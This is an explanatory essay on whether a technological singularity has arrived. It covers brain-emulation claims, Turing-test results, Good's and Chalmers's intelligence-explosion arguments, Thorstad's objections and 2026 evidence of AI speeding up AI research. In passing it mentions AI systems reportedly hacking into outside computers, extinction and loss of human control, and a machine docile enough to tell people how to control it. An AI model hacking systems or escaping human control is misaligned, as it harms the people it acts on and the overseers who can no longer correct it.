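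The mouse simulation is more detailed. In November 2025, researchers in Japan and Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex, with 26 billion connections between neurons, on Fugaku, one of the world's fastest supercomputers. Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations* calls the result a "virtual copy" of the cortex, but the team built it from databases of cell types and connections, so it doesn't copy any individual mouse's cortex. GeekWire (2025) reports that the program needed up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity and that the model couldn't rewire its own connections as a living brain does. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, warned GeekWire that being able to run such a model doesn't make it complete or accurate.

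In March 2026, Eon Systems, a San Francisco company, claimed to have uploaded a fruit fly. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* describes a model of more than 125,000 neurons and 50 million connections that controlled a virtual fly body. In the company's video, the virtual fly walks, grooms itself and feeds.

Two weeks later, the biologist Bing Wen Brunton and her team responded by connecting the same kind of fly body to a model of a roundworm's nervous system. They used machine learning to translate the worm's signals into leg movements, and the fly walked. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* explains that a walking fly is therefore poor evidence of a working fly brain. One neuroscientist thought any random network might have done as well. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues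 that the body model already contained the walking and grooming routines, and that the brain model only switched them on. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering and a co-author of the 2025 survey of the field, conceded that the company's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly" and said he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports on a much larger project with a similar name, which plans to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years. The article also notes doubts about whether the plan is feasible or useful. A model trained to match brain data could help doctors a great deal and still be a simulation, like the model trained on the diary.

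### Neither necessary nor sufficient

These numbers matter a lot to anyone who hopes to be uploaded, but they are little help in judging whether a singularity is near. Our inability to upload even a fly would mean that a singularity is centuries away only if uploading were the sole route to greater-than-human intelligence, and none of Vinge's four routes mentions it. An upload more intelligent than any human would fit his first route, superhumanly intelligent computers, but so would a program that wasn't based on anyone's brain. Repeated embryo selection, if it worked, would produce greater-than-human intelligence without an intelligent computer.

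Chalmers uses emulation only to argue that human-level AI is possible. The brain is a machine, he argues, and people will eventually be able to emulate it. An emulated brain would behave roughly as the original does, so there will be AI. This argument would hold even if engineers built human-level AI first by some easier method. To conclude that there will be a system more intelligent than the most intelligent human, Chalmers needs the separate premise that people will soon extend the first AI into something better.

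He needs it because a faithful copy has the same abilities as its original. If Eon really had uploaded a fly, the result would have been about as intelligent as a fly. An upload of the most capable person who ever lived would be among the greatest feats of engineering in history, but it would match the human baseline without exceeding it.

The Carboncopies Foundation, which works on brain emulation, argues that an ordinary AI succeeds by doing a task well, while an emulation succeeds by matching the internal activity of the living brain, even if another method would finish the task faster or better. By this standard, an emulation that proved theorems its original could never have proved would be a bad copy, though it might be a very capable machine.

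Speed is the obvious way around this. An upload that ran a thousand times faster than its original would get through a career in a couple of weeks. But it would have only what Vinge called weak superhumanity, which is enough only if speed counts as intelligence. On the safer reading, it doesn't, and the fast copy still only equals the person. For now, an upload would run slower than its original. At the speed of the mouse simulation, it would need 32 years to live through one year.

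Uploading would make a mind easier to improve, which is probably the best reason to connect it with the singularity. Engineers could add neurons without being limited by the size of the skull, test a change on a spare copy and undo it if it went wrong. If an edited copy were more intelligent than every unenhanced human, it would meet the definition. Anyone claiming a singularity on these grounds would have to show that the edits raised the copy's intelligence above the human level, because an unedited upload would only match the original brain.

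### Merging, uploading and Crowcroft's complaint

Many readers learned the word "singularity" from Kurzweil, whose version ends with people and machines merging. This merger is different from uploading, though the two are easy to confuse. A person who merges with machines keeps their living brain and adds to it, while uploading copies the brain, and the original may not survive. A merged person who outthought every unenhanced human would meet the definition through intelligence amplification, without uploading.

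In 2026, after Elon Musk and Sam Altman had suggested that the singularity might already have arrived, Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity* quoted Jon Crowcroft, a professor of communications systems at Cambridge. He blames the hype on a "deliberate confusion" with what he calls the "human singularity", in which people become more or less immortal by moving their consciousness into computers. He considers that idea "total gibberish right now".

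The complaint is partly right. Uploading a person is far out of reach, as the 104 corrected human cells show, and a listener who hears "singularity" and thinks of immortality has been misled. But the article gives no evidence that anyone encouraged the mistake on purpose. The events Musk cited, AI systems hacking into outside computers and solving open mathematical problems, have nothing to do with uploading. Crowcroft's wording also treats uploading as one established sense of "singularity". Under the definition, uploading is at most a means of creating greater-than-human intelligence, so the failure to upload anyone doesn't refute a claim about superhuman AI. Such a claim might well be false, but to refute it a skeptic has to show that the AI isn't superhuman.

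### Whether the copy is the same person

Suppose a dying mathematician has her brain scanned, and a computer runs the copy, which has her memories and sense of humor. Philosophers disagree about whether she has survived. The question becomes harder if the hospital runs two copies, since they can't both be her if they are different people.

An examiner can test whether the copy has greater-than-human intelligence without knowing whether it is the mathematician or only something that resembles her, because its score will be the same either way. If engineers later improve it until nobody can match it, they will have created a greater-than-human intelligence in both cases. Chalmers also separates these questions. He asks whether an uploaded person would be conscious and would still be the same person when he discusses the place of humans after a singularity, and he argues separately about whether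 there will be one.

The same system can meet the standard for one of the two questions and fail the standard for the other. If the language model trained on a diary were better than any human at every kind of intellectual work but still made up its childhood memories, it would meet the definition but fail as a way for the diarist to survive death.

### Passing for human

People who call an AI humanlike may mean that it converses like a person, that its design resembles a brain, that it has human motives, or that it is conscious. A machine could have any one of these traits without the others.

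Conversation is the easiest humanlike ability to test, and the best-known test is Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both trying to seem human, and then says which is the person. The machine passes if interrogators can't reliably tell.

In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran this game with 126 undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people recruited online. The interrogator chatted with a human and an AI at the same time on a split screen for up to five minutes. The AI's replies arrived after a delay that imitated reading and typing. After excluding some data, they analyzed 1,023 games.

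They tested three language models and ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s included to check that the interrogators were paying attention. They tested two of the models both with and without a persona, a set of instructions for acting like a particular kind of person. The table shows how often interrogators picked the AI as the human. A rate of 50 percent means the interrogators did no better than guessing.

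| System | Undergraduates | Online participants | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

Both models passed when they used the persona, and interrogators chose GPT-4.5 over the real person almost three times out of four. That result is superhuman only in a narrow sense. The test measured the skill of seeming human in a five-minute chat, and the people GPT-4.5 beat were students and online volunteers, not the most convincing humans available.

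The persona was a slightly nerdy, introverted 19-year-old who mostly replies in fewer than five words, leaves out apostrophes and doesn't know much about the world. GPT-4.5 therefore did best without showing most of what it could do, much as Kurzweil had predicted.

Interrogators rarely tested for intelligence. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent of games, while small talk came up in 61 percent. Their verdicts were among the most accurate when they judged a witness to be human because the witness didn't know something. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures humanlikeness and is not a direct test of intelligence.

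The neuroscientist Anil Seth told Live Science that the Turing test is "a test of human gullibility rather than machine intelligence". The data offer some support for this, because ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, fooled people in nearly a quarter of its games. But some of those interrogators judged it human because they thought an AI wouldn't be so rude or sarcastic, which was a sensible guess about modern chatbots but wrong about ELIZA. Winning also takes more than a gullible judge, because the machine has to seem more human than an actual person in the same game.

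A greater-than-human intelligence might fail the Turing test. If it answered every question instantly and correctly, or declined to pretend to be human, interrogators would quickly identify it.

### Brainlike design and humanlike motives

Chess provided an early example of a machine that beats people without working as they do. When Deep Blue defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997, it examined around 200 million positions per second, while Kasparov could look at only a handful and used judgment to choose them. Grandmasters had helped prepare the machine's opening moves, but no human plays chess by searching that way. Its win still counted, even though its search was unlike Kasparov's thinking.

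The same holds for general intelligence. A machine that solves problems of every kind better than the best human meets the definition whether or not its parts resemble neurons. The Fudan simulation has 86 billion neurons, but that resemblance to a brain doesn't help it meet the definition. Brunton's worm-driven fly shows that a machine can behave like an animal without having anything like that animal's brain.

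There may be good reasons to choose to build a brainlike AI anyway. Zanichelli and colleagues mention the hope that an AI with an architecture like ours would be easier to align with human values.

Motives are harder to set aside, because intelligence, the ability to solve problems and reach goals, seems to require wanting something. But the goals can come from outside the machine, as the rewards do in Legg and Hutter's formula. A machine that designs bridges because someone asked it to is pursuing a goal, and it needn't be ambitious or afraid of being switched off.

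To surpass people at tasks such as negotiating or comforting a patient, a machine would have to understand human motives but wouldn't have to share them, just as a good counselor for gamblers doesn't have to enjoy gambling. One objection is that a mind without human feelings would do badly at these tasks, and so would never surpass people across the board. Whether such a machine could learn enough about people from the outside is an open question, which examiners can test by giving it the tasks.

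Vinge did not expect even humanlike minds to have human motives. He thought that a world after the singularity would still have jobs for minds of about human ability, some of them working inside larger minds. Some might be very humanlike, he wrote, but with a one-sided dedication "that would put them in a mental hospital in our era". The definition of the singularity leaves open whether such goals would be good or bad for people.

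### Vinge's word "awake"

Consciousness means having experiences. The definition doesn't mention it, but Vinge's lecture seems to. The first of his four routes is computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent, and the second is a network that may "wake up". He also writes of "self-aware machines" and imagines a surprised researcher protesting that all the earlier models were "catatonic".

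By "awake" he may mean conscious, since he lists it alongside superhuman intelligence, as though a computer could have one without the other. But he puts the word in quotation marks nearly every time, and he omits it where it would matter most, in the sentence that names the cause of the coming change. In his second route, a network that "wakes up" becomes a single superhumanly intelligent entity, which suggests that he was distinguishing mere equipment from something that thinks for itself. The word is probably a loose metaphor that still partly implies consciousness.

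Consciousness would be a bad condition to add to the definition, because no accepted test can show whether a machine is conscious, so nobody could confirm that a singularity had happened. Claims of machine consciousness can also serve as marketing. Live Science reports that the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna regard the whole idea of conscious machines as a tactic for promoting AI products. A company that suggests its model is conscious has given no evidence that the model is more intelligent than a human.

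Consciousness may matter more than intelligence for other purposes. For example, if an AI can suffer, people may have moral obligations to it regardless of its intelligence.

### Searle's argument and Penrose's

Vinge granted that the singularity might never come, and cited arguments by the philosopher John Searle and the mathematical physicist Roger Penrose as possible reasons. He treated the two arguments together, but only one bears on the definition of the singularity.

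In 1980 Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes, copies out the shapes the book prescribes and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, although he understands none of them. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that running the right program therefore can't be enough for understanding.

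Philosophers have raised many objections to the argument. A common reply is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system of man, book and room does. Claims about the singularity are simpler to judge if we grant Searle's conclusion. His story already assumes that the answers are good. If a better rule book produced answers that included new cures, better engines and proofs that no mathematician could find, then on Searle's view nobody in the room would understand any of them, but the cures would still work.

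Chalmers stipulates that intelligence is measured wholly by behavior. He points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. Someone who thinks that intelligence requires understanding can reject the stipulation, but would then have to say that no singularity had occurred even if a machine without understanding outperformed every human at every task. They can use the word that way, but they should say so, because most listeners would take "there has been no singularity" to mean that people were still ahead.

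Searle's argument doesn't imply that machines would perform poorly, since a machine that understood nothing could still design chips. It therefore doesn't support Vinge's worry that, if critics such as Searle were right, the result might be his scenario in which hardware stops improving.

Penrose's argument does predict such a failure, at least in mathematics. It starts from a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931, and one version runs as follows:

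1. Suppose that a computer program prints statements about arithmetic and never prints a false one.
2. Gödel's method produces a statement, G, that is true if and only if the program never prints G.
3. If the program printed G, then G would be false, and the program would have printed a false statement. So it never prints G, which makes G true.
4. A mathematician can follow this reasoning and see that G is true, while the program can never print it.
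5. The same goes for every such program, so no program can do everything that a mathematician can.

Penrose concluded that the brain does something no computer can do, and suggested that it relies on an unknown kind of quantum physics. If he is right, a computer can't match people at every intellectual task, let alone surpass them. Unlike Searle's argument, this would count directly against any claim that a computer meets the definition.

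The fourth step is the weak one, because a mathematician can see that G is true only by knowing that the program never prints a falsehood. That may be possible for a short program, but nobody could check it for a program as complicated as a mathematician's brain, and real mathematicians do make mistakes. At most, it follows that if a program matched our mathematical ability and never erred, we couldn't prove that it never erred. Most logicians and computer scientists reject Penrose's conclusion for reasons like these.

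Even if Penrose's argument worked, it would rule out less than it seems to. It concerns one peculiar type of statement, and a computer could fail to recognize that those are true and still surpass everyone at medicine, engineering and the rest of mathematics. The open problems that AI systems have recently solved show how much mathematics the argument leaves within a computer's reach. They don't refute Penrose, because his argument is compatible with a program finding a proof that exists in an ordinary formal system. Someone who applied the every-task rule strictly could still deny that a computer that failed only on these statements had greater-than-human intelligence, but hardly any mathematician works on them.

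Chalmers adds that a superhuman AI doesn't have to be a computer in the ordinary sense. Penrose allows that the brain is a physical mechanism, so if it uses special quantum processes, engineers could in principle build a device that uses them too. Chalmers answers Hubert Dreyfus, another critic of AI, similarly. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules for handling symbols, but this doesn't rule out machines that work more like networks of neurons, as today's language models do.

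Penrose's argument also doesn't apply to the biological routes. A person whose brain had been improved by technology would still have whatever Penrose thinks computers lack, and could meet the definition even if no computer ever did.

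## Intelligence explosion and unpredictability: predicted consequences, not conditions

Many people expect the first greater-than-human intelligence to set off an intelligence explosion, in which smarter minds build still smarter ones. Many also expect that nobody will be able to foresee what happens afterward. Vinge called the intelligence explosion the essence of the singularity in one passage, and he chose the word "singularity" because of the unpredictability. Both are predictions about what such an intelligence would lead to. They aren't part of the definition, and they depend on assumptions it doesn't include.

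### Good's argument

In 1965, Good argued that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow the creation of an ultraintelligent machine. He reasoned that such a machine would far surpass everyone at intellectual activities, including designing machines, so it could design better machines than people can.

Chalmers fills in a step that Good left out. If people designed the machine, it is no more intelligent than the best machine people can design. Because the machine is a better designer than people are, it can design something more intelligent than that, and so more intelligent than itself. Its successor can then do the same.

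Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His argument shows at most that the machine could build a better one, and it might never build it because it lacks chips, permission or a reason to do so. Good also assumes that a machine that outdoes any one human designer would outdo many working together. Thousands of engineers build today's AI systems, so a machine that is better than each of them may still be a worse designer than the company that made it. Running many copies of the machine might close that gap, if someone can pay for them.

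A mind that only just meets the definition is further from an intelligence explosion than Good's machine, because it has to surpass the most capable person overall but could still be mediocre at engineering.

### Chalmers's premises

To AI (at least average human intelligence) and AI+ (more than the most intelligent human has), Chalmers's version adds a third level, AI++, which is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

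1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Each line carries the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, an energy shortage, a law against the research, or lack of interest. Chalmers doesn't count everything that would prevent a singularity as a defeater, because that would make the conclusion nearly empty.

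The arrival of AI+ meets the definition, so a singularity by this route requires only the first two premises. An explosion also requires the claim that AI+ leads to AI++. Someone who accepts the first two premises but rejects that claim believes in a singularity under the definition, but not in Chalmers's sense, because Chalmers reserves the word for the explosion.

Chalmers supports the claim that AI will arrive with an argument from evolution as well as one from brain emulation. Evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. An opponent could answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat.

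The step from AI to AI+ relies on what Chalmers calls an extendible method, which people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction isn't extendible, because getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation isn't clearly extendible either, because beyond a certain point, improving it makes the copy more accurate but not more intelligent. Machine learning probably is extendible, since engineers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, which makes this step look stronger now than it did in 2010.

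The last step rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose that each machine designs a successor 10 percent more intelligent. After 49 generations, the newest machine is more than 100 times as intelligent as the first designer. At two years per generation, that takes 98 years, which is too slow to call an explosion.

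The process goes much faster if each generation also thinks twice as fast as the one before. Two years of design work then take one year, then six months, then three months, and all 49 generations fit into less than four years. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion and credits the argument to the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff, who published it in 1985. Either kind of explosion could happen without the other.

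Diminishing returns would change the outcome. If the gains were 10 percent, then 5, then 2.5, and kept halving, the total gain would level off at about 21 percent. The resulting machines might still be more intelligent than any human, so a singularity could occur under the definition without an explosion.

Chalmers concedes that whether the thesis holds depends on how intelligence is measured. If it holds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on another that ranks every system in the same order, perhaps a logarithmic one. His second version concerns particular abilities, and requires only one self-amplifying ability, such as programming, and others that increase along with it. Programming ability might then grow explosively while the ability to settle wars barely improved.

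He thinks the most likely obstacles are motivational. People might choose not to build AI+, or an AI+ might decide that a successor isn't in its interests. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the US military might try to prevent such research, the consensus was that it wouldn't, because a foreign power might then get there first.

### Three growth curves and one baseline

A simple equation shows how far the definition and the explosion can come apart:

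dI/dt = cI^r

This is Sandberg's equation for the growth of knowledge, with knowledge replaced by I, the intelligence of the best AI on some agreed scale. The constant c sets the pace, and r measures how strongly intelligence helps to produce more intelligence. Suppose that I starts at 1, that c is 0.5 per year, and that the human baseline is 4, an arbitrary choice.

| r | Intelligence after t years | After 1 year | Reaches the human baseline of 4 | Reaches 1,000 |
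|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + 0.25t)² | 1.56 | 4 years | About 122 years |
| 1 | e^(0.5t) | 1.65 | 2.8 years | 13.8 years |
| 2 | 1/(1 − 0.5t) | 2.00 | 1.5 years | Just under 2 years |

All three machines pass the human baseline within four years, so the definition can apply to each. Only the machine with r = 2 explodes in the strict sense, since its formula gives infinite intelligence at two years. A real machine would hit some limit outside the equation before then. With r = 0.5, intelligence still rises by a larger amount each year, but the percentage gain shrinks, from 50 percent a year at the start to 25 percent at the human baseline.

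The equation has no upper limit, so any of these machines eventually passes any given level. If the engineers' methods stopped producing improvements at 3, none of the machines would reach the human baseline. The model therefore shows that a singularity doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but not that a singularity will happen.

In effect, Yudkowsky treats the size of r as a question of how much minds gain by using their thinking to improve their thinking, and he calls this an open problem.

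### Thorstad's case against explosive growth

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) challenges these growth assumptions in detail. The hypothesis is that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, and denies only that their intelligence will then grow explosively for long enough to far exceed it.

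Part of the case against an intelligence explosion is about the burden of proof. Growth of 2 percent a year would take almost 350 years to multiply intelligence by a thousand, so defenders of an explosion need growth that is far faster and that lasts. Fast growth often slows down. Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which world population became infinite on November 13, 2026. The actual population on that date was a little over eight billion.

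Good ideas also get harder to find, because researchers pick the easy ones first. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chipmakers kept doubling the number of transistors on a chip, but the productivity of their research fell eighteen-fold.

A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process. If engineers could make nine-tenths of a computation instantaneous, the whole computation would run only ten times faster. Some bottlenecks are physical, such as building factories, mining materials, and keeping circuits cool when their transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom.

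Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than the resources that go into it. The largest chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. In chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains.

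In Bostrom's account, intelligence grows at a rate equal to the design effort divided by recalcitrance, the effort that one more unit of intelligence takes. Once the AI does the designing, the effort is proportional to its intelligence, I, so r depends on how recalcitrance changes as I rises. If recalcitrance stays constant, r is 1. If it is inversely proportional to I, r is 2 and there is an explosion. If it rises with the square root of I, r is 0.5.

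Bostrom's evidence for falling recalcitrance is the regular doubling of computer power, which he supposes came from roughly constant effort. Thorstad answers that the eighteen-fold fall in productivity shows the effort wasn't constant, so recalcitrance was rising. That seems right, and it removes the best historical evidence for r = 2.

Chalmers's evidence for proportionality is not much stronger. He argues that a fairly small difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person led to the difference between a computer and nothing of importance. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the very beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had not yet been made. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability, even though someone could be more intelligent than Turing and much worse at designing machines.

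### Replies to Thorstad

Falling research productivity doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Companies kept improving chips for decades by hiring more researchers, even as the productivity of chip research fell. If AI systems do the research, better AI increases the research effort, and an explosion depends on whether that effort grows faster than the difficulty of further improvement.

In a 2025 analysis for Forethought, a research organization, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson express that question as a number they also call r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. They consider a world in which AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, so doubling software efficiency doubles the number of artificial researchers the chips can run. Each doubling of efficiency takes 11 percent less time than the one before if r is 1.2,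 and 19 percent more if r is 0.8. Based on past improvements in algorithms, they think a value above 1 is plausible, but they are very uncertain. They also take seriously the objection that experiments need computing power, which can't grow if the stock of chips is fixed.

Another Forethought paper of that year, by Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design, or chip production. Most of the physical obstacles Thorstad describes involve chips and factories, so they would slow the two chip loops much more than the software loop. A software loop could begin without a new factory, though it might run out of improvements sooner.

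The evidence from chess is also ambiguous. A player with a 400-point rating lead can expect to score ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player with an 800-point lead can expect to score a hundred. A linear gain in rating is therefore an exponential gain in the odds, and nobody knows which scale is right for intelligence. This weakens the claim that progress has been merely linear, but it isn't enough to defend the prediction of an intelligence explosion.

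Thorstad shows that the philosophical arguments for an intelligence explosion leave a large gap. The further claim that the falsity of the explosion hypothesis "should be uncontroversial" was already bold in 2024 and is more so now. Thorstad also allows that scarcer ideas may not be much of an obstacle to research that goes "a hop, skip or jump beyond current knowledge", and the definition requires only a small step past the best human. Thorstad's arguments therefore don't support the claim that no machine will ever surpass people.

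### AI in AI research in late 2026

METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, had a small team examine Anthropic's internal data and interview about fifteen employees over eleven weeks. The main estimate in the resulting report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

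The estimate uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other developers lowers the figure to 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not apply to messier work.

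Outsiders can't check a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations.

Code counts are a rougher measure. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) explains that this doesn't mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of a researcher's job. He still infers that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' effective output, under standard economic assumptions and if the new code is as good as the old. Others at METR disagree.

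Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to infer how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes partly from bigger training runs and partly from better methods. If only the methods have sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the overall rate of progress. Finding better methods takes both labor and computing power for experiments. In a simple model that weights these equally, doubling the output with the same computing power takes four times the labor, and tripling it takes nine. After adjusting upward because ideas are getting harder to find, Cotra estimates roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put the figure at about twelve.

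If that is right, ten times the labor has only doubled the pace, which fits Thorstad's picture of scarce ideas and bottlenecks rather well. But no company could have got the same effect by hiring, and the labor may keep growing. According to Cotra's subtitle, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement), Mowshowitz (2026) stresses that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but he allows that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could still appear.

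Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which the company meets if it observes or expects AI to have plausibly doubled its rate of progress, compared with the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic said in its share sale filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that it already has.

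In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described recursive self-improvement as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The newspaper also links self-improvement to more frequent releases, but these may not mean faster progress, since a company can release the same gains in smaller steps. METR's estimate deserves more weight than a remark in an interview because it is based on an index and internal data.

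In the newspaper's account, recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help scientists design, train and debug the next systems. People are still part of that process, and it could continue for years without an intelligence explosion.

None of this evidence determines the value of r. A faster rate of progress since October 2025 would fit a steady climb at the new rate and the start of a curve that keeps getting steeper equally well. Telling them apart would take several more years of measurements, or a few more very surprising months.

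Self-improvement does not show that the definition applies. Chalmers notes that a feedback loop could in principle begin with a system far below the human level, if that system could improve itself or design better ones. A model that speeds up programming might be part of such a loop and still be worse than an ordinary adult at learning a new job. Some commentators treat self-improvement as part of what "singularity" means, but under this definition, a company that proves its AI is improving its AI must still compare the resulting system's intelligence with that of people.

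### Whether anyone can foresee what a smarter mind will do

Vinge encountered the problem of unpredictability as a writer. In the 1960s he wanted to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence, and the editor John W. Campbell told him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. It is hard for an author to give a character better ideas than the author has.

The argument behind this is easiest to see in chess. If you could predict Garry Kasparov's every move, you could play those moves yourself and be as good at chess as he is. So if he is better than you, there must be moves of his that you can't predict. Similarly, if chemists could name the drug that a superhuman machine was about to design, they wouldn't need the machine.

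Yudkowsky made the usual reply in 2008. He accepted all of this but pointed out that you can still predict that Kasparov will win. You know he is trying to win and is good at it, so you can foresee the result without foreseeing his moves. The prediction gets safer as the gap in skill grows, although the stronger player's moves get harder for the opponent to guess. A player rated 400 points above the opponent can expect to score about 91 percent in a long match, and one rated 800 points above about 99 percent.

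The reply is good, but the chess example makes it look stronger than it is. In chess, everyone knows what Kasparov wants, the rules don't change, and the game ends in one of three ways. People who don't know what a superhuman mind wants can predict very little from knowing that it will probably succeed. They would also struggle to predict a contest between two such minds of similar ability, just as they can't reliably pick the winner between two grandmasters with the same rating.

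The definition therefore implies a modest amount of unpredictability. Where a mind surpasses everyone, people often won't be able to predict its answer, although the best answer is sometimes obvious, and engineers might run a copy of the machine first to see what it does. This kind of ignorance isn't new, since hardly anyone can predict what a pocket calculator will show for the product of two eight-digit numbers, even though they know it will be correct.

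A greater-than-human intelligence would make history as a whole unpredictable only if it had a great deal of influence and people couldn't foresee how it would use it. A machine in a government laboratory that only checks treaties and old proofs would give answers nobody expected but barely change the next year's news. Some forecasts would hold even with a far more powerful machine. For example, astronomers expect a total solar eclipse on September 14, 2099, and intelligence alone couldn't change that date.

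Vinge also treated the future as partly predictable. In the same lecture in which he wrote that our models must be discarded, he predicted much faster progress and the end of the human era. He seems to have thought people could foresee a rough outline but none of the detail. If so, his view is closer to Yudkowsky's than the chess example suggests, and they disagree only about how much of the outline anyone can fill in.

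The future can become hard to predict without any greater-than-human mind, so bewilderment at the news does not show that the singularity has come, although people sometimes take it as a sign. In the summer of 2019, almost nobody foresaw that a virus would leave the world's airports nearly empty the following spring.

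## Doom and paradise: outcomes the definition leaves open

A technological singularity could be the best thing that ever happens to people, or it could lead to human extinction. The definition covers both cases. What happens to people afterward depends on other things, such as the new mind's goals, how much power it gets and who controls it.

### Vinge's range of outcomes

The end of the human era, as Vinge predicts it in his 1993 lecture, need not mean extinction. Much of the confusion probably comes from the abstract, where a hurried reader may take his two predictions, superhuman intelligence and the end of the human era, for a single event, and the end of the era for extinction. Vinge then asks whether people can guide events "so that we may survive", which would be a pointless question if the era could end only with everyone's death. *Deep Dive* (2023), a commentary on the lecture, takes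 the end of the era to mean that people no longer shape the world with the power they have now, which fits the rest of the lecture better.

Vinge lists extinction as a possibility, and adds that it may not be the scariest one, given how people treat animals. He also imagines a willing servant, a thousand times as capable as its owner, that could grant every safe wish and still have 99.9 percent of its time free. The result would be a universe that people never really understood, "but filled with benevolent gods". In the best case he can think of, people become their own successors, those who prefer to stay as they are are treated kindly, and nobody has to die.

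Even the best case troubled him, because he thought that a mind of fixed capacity would begin to repeat itself like a tape loop after a few thousand years, while one that kept growing might eventually feel little kinship with the person it had once been. He concluded that the new era was too different to fit "the classical frame of good and evil", which assumes separate minds that can't merge or copy themselves.

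Vinge believed nobody could prevent the singularity, but he didn't think its arrival fixed the outcome. He compared it to an avalanche, which a small push can start, and said people were free to set the initial conditions. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be safer than building AI. A reviewer of his draft pointed out that amplification could create "a rather sinister elite", and Vinge conceded that a machine built from nothing might be kinder than a mind descended from millions of years of deadly competition. Good had also left the outcome open by adding the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it.

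### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals can vary independently, like positions along the two perpendicular axes of a graph. A machine might be brilliant and care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom therefore rejects two common inferences: that a sufficiently intelligent mind would be kind because it would understand what is right, and that it would want to dominate, as ambitious people do.

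The "almost" covers a few exceptions. A very simple mind cannot hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

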